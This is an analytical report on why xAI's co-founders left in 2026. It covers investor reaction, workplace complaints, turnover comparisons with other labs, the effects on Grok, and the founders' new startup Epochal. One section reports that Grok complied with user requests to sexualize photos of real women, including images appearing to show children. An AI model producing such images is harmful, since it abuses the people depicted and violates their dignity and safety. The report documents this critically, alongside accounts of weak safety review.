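On 16 June, four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds with ties to labor unions, complained to the SEC about SpaceX's filing. According to Bloomberg Government, it objected that the filing mentioned neither the co-founders' departures nor Musk's post about rebuilding xAI from the foundations. It also thought SpaceX should have considered an impairment test, an accounting check on whether assets are still worth their recorded value.

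The complaint about the founders is reasonable. Investors who read about possible turnover would have wanted to know that the entire founding team apart from Musk had already left. The argument about impairment is weaker. SpaceX treated the merger as a deal between two companies that Musk already controlled, and companies normally carry over the old accounting values in such deals. SpaceX therefore probably never recorded the $250 billion price as an asset that it could write down.

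SOC owned no SpaceX stock and had criticized the company before, so it wasn't a neutral observer. SpaceX didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg. It may have said nothing about the founders because it thought they no longer mattered or because it thought they mattered too much to mention, so its silence doesn't help explain why they left.

### The listing

Investors had doubts about xAI before most of the founders left. According to Axios, Michael Sobel of the investment firm Scenic Management said that with "a clean SpaceX IPO [first public sale of shares], everyone is super stoked", but that combining several companies made investors hesitate. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, was more positive and thought the merger turned a rocket company into a provider of critical infrastructure. After Wu and Ba left, Nolan warned that further exits could "spook potential investors" and complicate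 Musk's plans.

By May much of the criticism was about price and control. In Axios's view, the listing depended on future growth and on investors' deference to Musk, because SpaceX had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion. On 10 June Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing, citing SpaceX's valuation, its governance and the advantages for insiders, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026).

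SpaceX listed two days later, raising $75 billion and making Musk the world's first trillionaire. Buyers paid 28 percent more per share than the merger price of four months earlier, although all eleven other founders had left by then. The exits didn't wreck the listing, as Nolan had feared they might, but they could still have lowered the price somewhat. Investors were also buying a profitable satellite internet business and the world's leading rocket company, and the share price doesn't separate those from xAI. Even the AI segment no longer depended only on Grok, because by June SpaceX was renting spare computing capacity to Anthropic, whose coding tool xAI had been trying to catch up with.

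## The case that workload, safety and outside offers drew people away

Former employees' complaints about xAI might explain why Wu, Ba or Pohlen would want to leave, which Musk's frustration over coding and the merger do little to explain. The former employees described exhausting hours, little concern for safety and a company that mostly copied its rivals. A founder who felt the same way had reason to leave even without a demotion, and any rival would have hired him.

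The main problem with this explanation is that almost all the complaints come from staff other than the six founders, who contributed little more than a few lines in their farewell posts.

### Hours and morale

The pressure began long before the merger. After Musk left his government role in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Their Washington Post investigation drew partly on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The company advised some staff not to take vacations in late spring or early summer, and work regularly ran into nights and weekends.

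Babu, citing the Financial Times, wrote that researchers were still leaving in March 2026 because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out. Staff also complained that the constant upheaval was damaging morale and holding xAI back. These pressures could partly explain why the exits came so close together. Each departure led to more reorganizing and more work for those who remained, so Wu's and Ba's exits may have made it easier for the next three to leave.

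Turnover also went well beyond the research teams. Nolan reported that xAI lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering in the year before Wu and Ba left. The first two had little to do with how well Grok wrote code, so coding can't have been xAI's only problem.

Of the six founders, only Yang and Pohlen hinted at exhaustion when they left. Overwork also doesn't explain the timing well. xAI was already demanding night and weekend work in the spring of 2025, yet Babuschkin was the only founder to leave in the rest of that year. Exhaustion builds up, so it may have contributed to the later exits, but something else probably determined when they happened.

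### Always catching up

Two anonymous former employees told Field that xAI was always following its rivals. One said it was "stuck in the catch-up phase", releasing new versions quickly without getting clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. The other said the company avoided anything nobody had tried before, and he didn't think it could beat OpenAI by repeating what OpenAI had done a year earlier.

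This could matter a great deal to someone like Ba or Wu, who had made his name with a new idea. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that top researchers said they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as money. xAI had plenty of computing power but, according to Field's sources, offered much less influence and freedom. Many release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk, and the second source said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

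But some of the criticism may have been aimed at the founders themselves. Field's first source complained that disagreements among xAI's leaders over product features sometimes stalled progress, and several of the six were among those leaders. Wu and Ba also ran the teams that would have made the riskier research bets, so they may have hated the catch-up strategy or helped choose it.

Kazemi, the researcher who had quit just before the merger, wrote that all AI laboratories, not just xAI, were building the same thing and that it was boring. That would be a good reason to start a company but not to join a rival laboratory.

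### The complaints about safety

Field's first source said xAI had let its safety team go and had almost no safety review left for its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. Many of his colleagues were disillusioned by this and by the company's focus on sexual content. The second source said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. He added that engineers released changes immediately and that for a long time no human reviewed them.

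Siddiqui and colleagues report that for most of 2025 only two or three people at xAI worked on AI safety, which included stopping users from building cyberweapons, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. They also report that three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. xAI began recruiting for new safety jobs early in 2026, so calling its safety effort "dead" was an exaggeration by February, but probably not a large one.

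Musk answered the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), a repost from a cryptocurrency news site. That approach can work if somebody checks each release, but Field's second source said that for a long time nobody at xAI did.

The Decoder's headline, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, links the founders' departures to these complaints. But the article relies on Field's two sources, and neither outlet identifies either source as a founder.

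### The Grok image scandal

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editing into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph of a real person. Users asked it to "undress" women or put them in sexual poses, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

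Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, but the estimate covers sexualized images whether or not the people in them are naked.

Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal images, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. X usually checked for child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. A newly edited picture isn't in any database, so the check often misses it. The safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

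xAI first restricted image generation to paying users. Later in January, X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever the law forbade them, but the Post found that people in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations. On 3 February French authorities searched X's Paris offices as part of another one, as Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, reported.

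Meanwhile, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. Musk had been pressing staff to increase the time people spent with the chatbot, which he measured in "user active seconds". Anyone at xAI who wanted stricter limits had to argue for restricting a product when its use was finally growing.

### Did safety have anything to do with Ba's exit?

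Ba led safety as well as research, and he left about a month after the worst of the scandal and a week after the Paris search. But no known report ties his exit to the scandal. Nolan and eWeek each covered the scandal and the departures in the same article without connecting them, and Ba didn't mention the scandal in his farewell post. The only specific cause anyone has reported is tension over model performance. Ba had also stayed after an earlier scandal, in the summer of 2025, when Grok praised Hitler on X.

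If there was a connection, Ba may have been unable to get the safeguards he wanted, or Musk may have blamed him for their absence. There is no direct evidence for either.

A lawsuit filed four months after Ba left makes the first possibility look less likely, if its claims are true. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim had led work on research infrastructure and on the tools for the later stages of Grok's training, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), which announced his new job there a week before he sued.

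Kim alleges that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety mechanisms Kim asked for and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit seeking damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, which reported the suit.

The lawsuit is mainly useful as evidence about the workplace. In it, Kim becomes the third former employee to describe safety as a low priority at xAI, this time under his own name. The lawsuit doesn't address why Ba left five months after the firing. Kim also claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, which seems to contradict what Field's second source said about Musk, but the two may have been talking about different risks. Kim's complaints included weapons of mass destruction, while Field's source was talking about images and the chatbot's tone. Musk could easily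 have wanted tests for weapons risks and fewer restrictions on images and tone.

### Offers from rivals

Meta has reportedly offered top researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to The Next Web. Few people can have received close to that, but a tenth of it would more than cover the $25 million in unvested stock that the founder in the earlier example gave up by leaving. A determined rival could therefore compensate a founder for the lost shares.

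Other laboratories hired xAI's staff. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok, not counting the founders, left in the months after the merger, according to The Information. In that period, Meta hired at least 11 people from xAI, and Thinking Machines, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, hired at least seven. Anthropic hired at least two during the year, as Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit* relayed. If the total was close to 50, these three companies hired about two in five of those who left.

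But the 50 include people xAI laid off or fired, who may have accepted offers only after losing their jobs. The hiring figures show where people went, and only the Financial Times's report that researchers were leaving after better offers from rivals suggests that the offers came first. xAI's recruiters also went back to candidates it had once rejected, often with better financial terms than before, so either xAI had been paying too little or recruiting had become harder.

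Fortune (2026) reported in January that young laboratories struggle to match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay, and that researchers may see the young laboratories' stock as riskier. These concerns gave xAI's founders less reason to leave after the merger made their shares easier to sell.

No report says any of the six had an offer from a rival before he decided to leave. In February, eWeek wrote that it wasn't clear whether a competitor had poached Wu or Ba.

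### How much of this was ordinary turnover?

Founders leave AI companies often enough that some of the six might have left xAI anyway. Of OpenAI's 11 founders, only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba were still at the company by the autumn of 2024, almost nine years after it began, according to Sherwood News. Palazzolo's org chart of the company, *OpenAI*, showed Altman and Brockman still there in July 2026.

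Thinking Machines has lost its founders faster than xAI did. Contrary Research lists six people who founded it in February 2025, and Axios reported that in late July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth to leave. Weng said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. She rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*), so health and another job can both contribute to a founder's departure.

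Anthropic hasn't lost any co-founders. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company's October 2026 prospectus names seven founders who will control 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. Mann, whom the company sometimes counts as an eighth founder, also still works there.

These histories give a rough estimate of how many exits xAI should have expected. The table leaves out each company's chief executive, converts the company's departures into a steady yearly rate and applies that rate to the eight founders who were at xAI on 1 January 2026. The last column covers the 71 days up to Zhang's exit.

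| Company and period | Founders at the start | Founders at the end | Loss per year | Expected exits among xAI's eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 to July 2026 | 5 | 1 | 67% | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, December 2015 to autumn 2024 | 10 | 2 | 17% | 0.3 |
| xAI, March 2023 to December 2025 | 11 | 8 | 11% | 0.2 |
| Anthropic, January 2021 to October 2026 | 6 (7 with Mann) | 6 (7 with Mann) | 0% | 0 |

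Until 2026 xAI had been losing founders a little more slowly than OpenAI. Even at Thinking Machines' pace, only one or two would have left in the ten weeks when six did. Yang, whose illness had nothing to do with the market for researchers, could count as one of those expected departures.

The estimate exaggerates how unusual the exits were, because founders don't leave independently. Two of Thinking Machines' founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI together in January 2026. The 71 days are also the worst stretch in xAI's history, and any company looks bad when judged only by its worst stretch. But these problems would have to be very large to turn an expected one or two exits into six, so most of the exits probably had a cause specific to xAI.

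Outside offers alone can't explain the departures, since Anthropic's founders could have had their pick of offers too and have stayed. One difference is that Anthropic's founders will jointly control their company, whereas xAI's had the title of founder but little formal say, because the board had a single director. That difference fits the complaints about how Musk ran xAI better than it fits the theory that rivals simply paid more.

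Musk's other companies may be a better comparison than other AI laboratories. The Next Web pointed out that Twitter lost most of its senior leaders and about 80 percent of its workforce within months of Musk buying it in 2022. By that standard, xAI's losses are much less surprising. But Musk laid off much of Twitter's staff, and mass layoffs do little to explain why a founder would resign.

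## What the departures cost xAI and where the founders went

Six days after SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure" and wouldn't be able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. His main reason was that the founding team "has left, or was fired", according to The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*. Musk held that xAI needed rebuilding with different people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that in March Musk apologized to the "many talented people" xAI had rejected, and that he and a colleague were going through old job applications to find good candidates among them.

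Nobody can know how xAI would have done if its founders had stayed. LeCun's view implied that Grok would fall further behind, while Musk's implied that it would improve under a new team that then settled down. Grok did improve, but the team didn't settle down.

### LeCun's verdict

Two months after LeCun spoke, Grok 4.6 had almost caught up with the best models. It was also much cheaper, at $6 per million output tokens compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Banks (2026) in *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack*. A low price can mean either an efficient model or an owner willing to lose money on it. Banks argued that a laboratory couldn't lose all its founders in March and catch up by August unless something other than the model mostly explained its recovery, and pointed to what SpaceX owns and its rivals have to rent.

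That is plausible because researchers often move between laboratories and take their knowledge of training methods with them. So a company with enough chips and money can probably get close to the best models without the people who built its early ones. Losing famous researchers is also common. Axios reported that Google lost two in July, when Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

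LeCun's second argument was that Musk would find it "very, very difficult" to recruit top people because of how he had treated the previous team, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). xAI could still attract some good researchers. Devendra Chaplot, who had worked at Facebook and Thinking Machines, joined in March, after most of the founders had gone. But more people moved in the opposite direction, and Thinking Machines alone hired at least seven from xAI that spring. Musk may also have bought Cursor partly to get a team of engineers he would have struggled to hire one by one.

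LeCun's third argument was that xAI rented out its "huge infrastructure" because Musk had no other way to recover the cost. Google alone pays SpaceX about $920 million a month in rent, or $2.76 billion a quarter, according to The Next Web. That is more than three times the AI segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and slightly more than its operating loss of $2.5 billion.

xAI may have been able to rent out so many chips because its research team was shrinking. A growing team would probably have found uses for them. But Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who took over xAI, had complained in April that it was using its chips badly, so it may have had more than it could use even with a full team.

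The loss isn't evidence that the departures hurt xAI. The quarter ended four days after the last founder left, and the segment was already losing billions in 2025, when most of the founders were still there.

The Next Web pointed out that LeCun also had an interest in the answer. His startup, AMI Labs, had raised about $1 billion in March on the theory that large language models are a dead end, and he and Musk have feuded for years. He would probably have been skeptical of xAI even if all eleven founders had stayed.

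### Macrohard

Of xAI's projects, Macrohard seemed to suffer most directly from a founder's exit. Pohlen left on 26 February, and by mid-March xAI had reportedly paused the work. The simplest explanation is that the project no longer had a leader.

However, companies usually replace a leader who leaves. When Nicolls reorganized xAI in April, he named new heads for pretraining, later training, coding, image and video training, products, data and infrastructure. Business Insider's account of his memo names nobody for Macrohard. It says Pohlen had "helped lead" the project, so others there may have been able to run it without him. xAI left Macrohard without a named head in the same weeks that Musk was holding long meetings about coding, which suggests he had decided Macrohard could wait.

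xAI had also cut part of the Macrohard team earlier in the year, according to Business Insider, which doesn't say whether this happened before or after Pohlen left. If the cuts came first, he spent his 16 days in charge of a shrinking project, and that could be why he left. If they came afterward, his exit may have made it easier for Musk to move people and money elsewhere. The fact that Musk had given him the job so recently slightly favors the second order. In either case, Pohlen's exit probably contributed to the pause without being the whole cause.

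xAI remained interested in the idea after the pause. SpaceX still listed Macrohard in its June prospectus, and in August the company released Grok Bot, which Banks describes as agents that watch a person do a task once and then keep doing it on a computer in the cloud. Macrohard was supposed to do something similar for office work, but it's unclear whether Grok Bot came out of Pohlen's project. If it did, his departure delayed xAI by a few months at most.

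### Grok Imagine

In February, Grok Imagine looked like xAI's biggest success. The company said Imagine had created six times as many images as Google's popular image generator, Nano Banana, Babu and Hu (2026) reported for Reuters. Musk had just put Zhang in charge of Imagine. Nine months later, SpaceX laid off about 60 Imagine staff in one week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They made up most of the team, so it had at most about 120 members before the layoffs.

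Zhang had been gone for eight months by the time of the layoffs in November. From April, Xuhui Jia, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Yukun Zhu led the training of image and video models, while Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, the two engineers hired from Cursor, ran the product. Zhang's absence may have made Imagine's models worse, but decisions made after he left are a much likelier cause of the layoffs.

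Imagine was already in trouble before Zhang left, because the image scandal had forced xAI to restrict features that were attracting new users. The number of images was a poor measure of success, because each one costs money to make and many users paid nothing. Musk may have decided that the computing power was worth more to other projects or to Google and Anthropic, which pay for it.

Like Macrohard, the Imagine team had lost some of its staff by April. If xAI made those cuts before 12 March, Zhang's unit was shrinking while he ran it, which would fit the Financial Times report that Musk took away his main duties. In that case, the trouble at Imagine helped cause his exit rather than resulting from it.

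The November layoffs are harder to reconcile with Musk's argument than with LeCun's. Musk's companies had chosen the people who ran Imagine after Zhang, but the team still lost most of its members. Musk may have been happy with their work and just no longer wanted the product.

### Pretraining and the last two founders

The case that the founders' exits did real damage is stronger for pretraining. Zhang had probably overseen it until 12 March. The Next Web reported on 28 March that Manuel Kroiss, who by then led the team, had told people that month that he was leaving too. xAI lost the two senior people most closely connected with pretraining within about two weeks.

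Nicolls gave the job to Chaplot in April, a month after he had joined the company. By mid-May, only a handful of people remained on the pretraining team, according to Briefs' *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information.

A team can lose a lot of knowledge when founders leave. Much of what makes a large training run succeed, such as knowing which data turned out to be bad or why an earlier run diverged, isn't in any published paper. New staff can read the code, but they may have to repeat some expensive mistakes. People also tend to follow managers they like working for, and Zhang and Kroiss later hired several former colleagues.

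Still, the exits may not have caused most of the shrinkage. The Information reported that xAI laid off or fired some of the people who left that spring. The April reorganization also put Aman Madaan, who had been running the Grok unit, in charge of a separate group for data pipelines and training workflows, and some people previously counted as pretraining staff may have moved to that group.

Grok's recovery over the summer is hard to explain if the departures crippled the pretraining team. xAI may have pretrained the underlying model before the founders left and improved it mostly through later training, where Cursor's data would have helped. In that case, the damage would show up only in later models. Alternatively, a few good people may have been enough, which would fit Wu's theory about small teams.

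Ross Nordeen, the last of the eleven co-founders to leave, left on Friday, 27 March. He wasn't a researcher. He reported directly to Musk, according to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, and The Next Web repeated Business Insider's description of him as Musk's "right-hand operator". xAI therefore lost less technical knowledge with his departure than with the others. But it's hard to attribute his departure to a failure to adapt to Musk's way of working, because he had worked for Musk at Tesla before xAI existed.

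Asia Business Daily says that Nordeen resigned, but Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Declares Elon Musk’s xAI 'Kind of a Failure'* mentions reporting that he left after the company had cut off his access to its systems. Both could be true, since companies often block a senior employee's access as soon as he gives notice, but they also do it when they dismiss someone. Without knowing whether the resignation or the loss of access came first, it is unclear whether Musk pushed him out.

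### Disorder at SpaceXAI

By mid-May xAI had a new name, SpaceXAI, which it kept until the October renaming. The change of managers mattered more, as Nicolls was now in charge and the chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, had left in April, according to Wayt's updated org chart. xAI had already lost another chief financial officer in the year before the merger.

In July, Bloomberg reported that xAI's leaders and priorities were changing and that many teams had one mission, to catch up with Anthropic's Claude. According to Elmarhar's summary in *Chaos at xAI* (2026), each major Claude update became a target for Grok, and staff had named some internal chat channels after Claude. Musk relied on executives from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, to steady the company.

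Engineers at the Palo Alto headquarters cheered the news of the merger on 2 February, and a few changed their profile pictures to show themselves as astronauts, according to *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*. But current and former employees quoted in the same article said that leaders' roles had since narrowed and that projects changed quickly. One described a constant "fire drill".

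Musk was already reorganizing teams and demoting managers in 2025, so the founders' exits can't have started the disorder, but they made it worse in at least one practical way. Several founders had run large teams and formed a layer of management between Musk and the rest of the staff. As they left, Business Insider found, he at times had dozens of people reporting directly to him. He couldn't follow that many people's work closely while also running Tesla and SpaceX, so decisions were likely to become slower or more erratic. Nicolls's reorganization was partly an attempt to fix this problem.

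The Next Web argued in March that no amount of money could rebuild a research culture after the people who created it had left. The August results are weak evidence against this, because they mostly show that xAI could match what others had done. A team that treats each Claude release as its next target can get very good without having many ideas of its own. But while most of the founders were still there, former employees had already complained that xAI was chasing other labs, so the company may never have had much of a research culture to lose.

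On balance, LeCun was wrong to think that xAI couldn't compete without its founders. Musk was right that other people could improve Grok, but his account leaves out the harm from the months of turnover that followed. The exits seem to have harmed pretraining and company management the most, and Imagine much less.

### Epochal

On 24 November 2026, Zhang, Dai and Kroiss announced Epochal, a startup that aims to build AI for forecasting events. According to Bloomberg, Zhang has put in $100 million of his own money, and the company has named no other investors (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). InternetUA's *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026) reports that an Epochal representative declined to discuss its funding and that the staff includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Musk's criticism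 of Zhang evidently didn't stop researchers at better-regarded laboratories from wanting to work for him.

All three founders of Epochal had worked on Grok's coding models, so their decision to start a company together suggests they didn't blame one another for the result.

The source of Zhang's $100 million isn't public, but his xAI shares are the most likely source. At the merger price, he would have had to sell about 1.3 million of them to raise that much before tax. If he sold shares, the merger helped to pay for Epochal.

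Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is meant to solve a problem with teaching AI to forecast. A person learns to make predictions by committing to one and then finding out what happened. An AI agent could practice much faster on past events, but if it searches today's web for clues about an old election, it will find the result. Time Portal lets the agent use the web as it was on a chosen date. It has three parts:

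- a search engine that returns only pages that existed at that time
- a page reader that opens the old version of each page
- a sandbox, a separate Linux computer for the agent to work on, with its clock, software and downloads set to the same date

The archive covers 1996 to 2026 and holds more than a trillion pages, with some sites recorded down to the minute. The team built the product in 90 days, and Zhang called it a warm-up project, according to *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI).

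To test whether the simulated past matched the real one, Epochal had agents forecast 347 open questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on whether events will happen. Weeks later, it gave the same questions to agents using Time Portal, set to the original dates. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

A high correlation suggests that little information leaked from the future. Suppose an agent originally gave a bill a 40 percent chance of passing, and the bill then failed. If the replayed web included a news story about the failure, the agent would probably lower its forecast to nearly zero. Many such changes would reduce the correlation. The test is less sensitive on easy questions, because an agent that gave an unlikely event a 1 percent chance would barely change its forecast after learning that the event didn't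 happen.

The result doesn't measure whether the forecasts were good. An agent that made the same bad predictions both times would get a perfect correlation. Time Portal also can't remove what a model learned in training. A model trained on text from 2025 has already learned who won the 2022 World Cup, even if the archive hides the result. For proper practice, Epochal has to use events that happened after the model's training data ends, or train a model only on older text.

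Epochal has a limited free version for developers. Constantin noted that it hasn't explained how it collected the archive or whether it has licenses for the pages, which could become a problem if publishers object.

Time Portal's history gives no sign that the company's three founders left xAI to build it. If the team really built the product from nothing in 90 days, they probably started in late August, five months after Kroiss left, though the three may have discussed a startup much earlier.

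### Wu, Ba, Pohlen and Yang

The other four of the six left xAI with only loose plans. Ba doesn't seem to have announced a new job or company since.

Yang had planned to advise xAI informally while he recovered. By April, most of the technical teams he might have advised had new leaders. The head of pretraining, the area closest to his research, had joined after he left. It's unclear whether Yang ever advised the company.

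InternetUA's article on Epochal also mentions other companies started by former xAI employees, but doesn't connect Wu, Ba, Pohlen or Yang with any of them. One is River AI, a personalized AI startup led by Igor Babuschkin, the founder who left xAI in August 2025. It raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, according to Constantin. Another is Humans&, a research laboratory that Yuchen He and Eric Zelikman helped create. The article gives only a few examples, so one of the four could easily have a new project that it doesn't mention.
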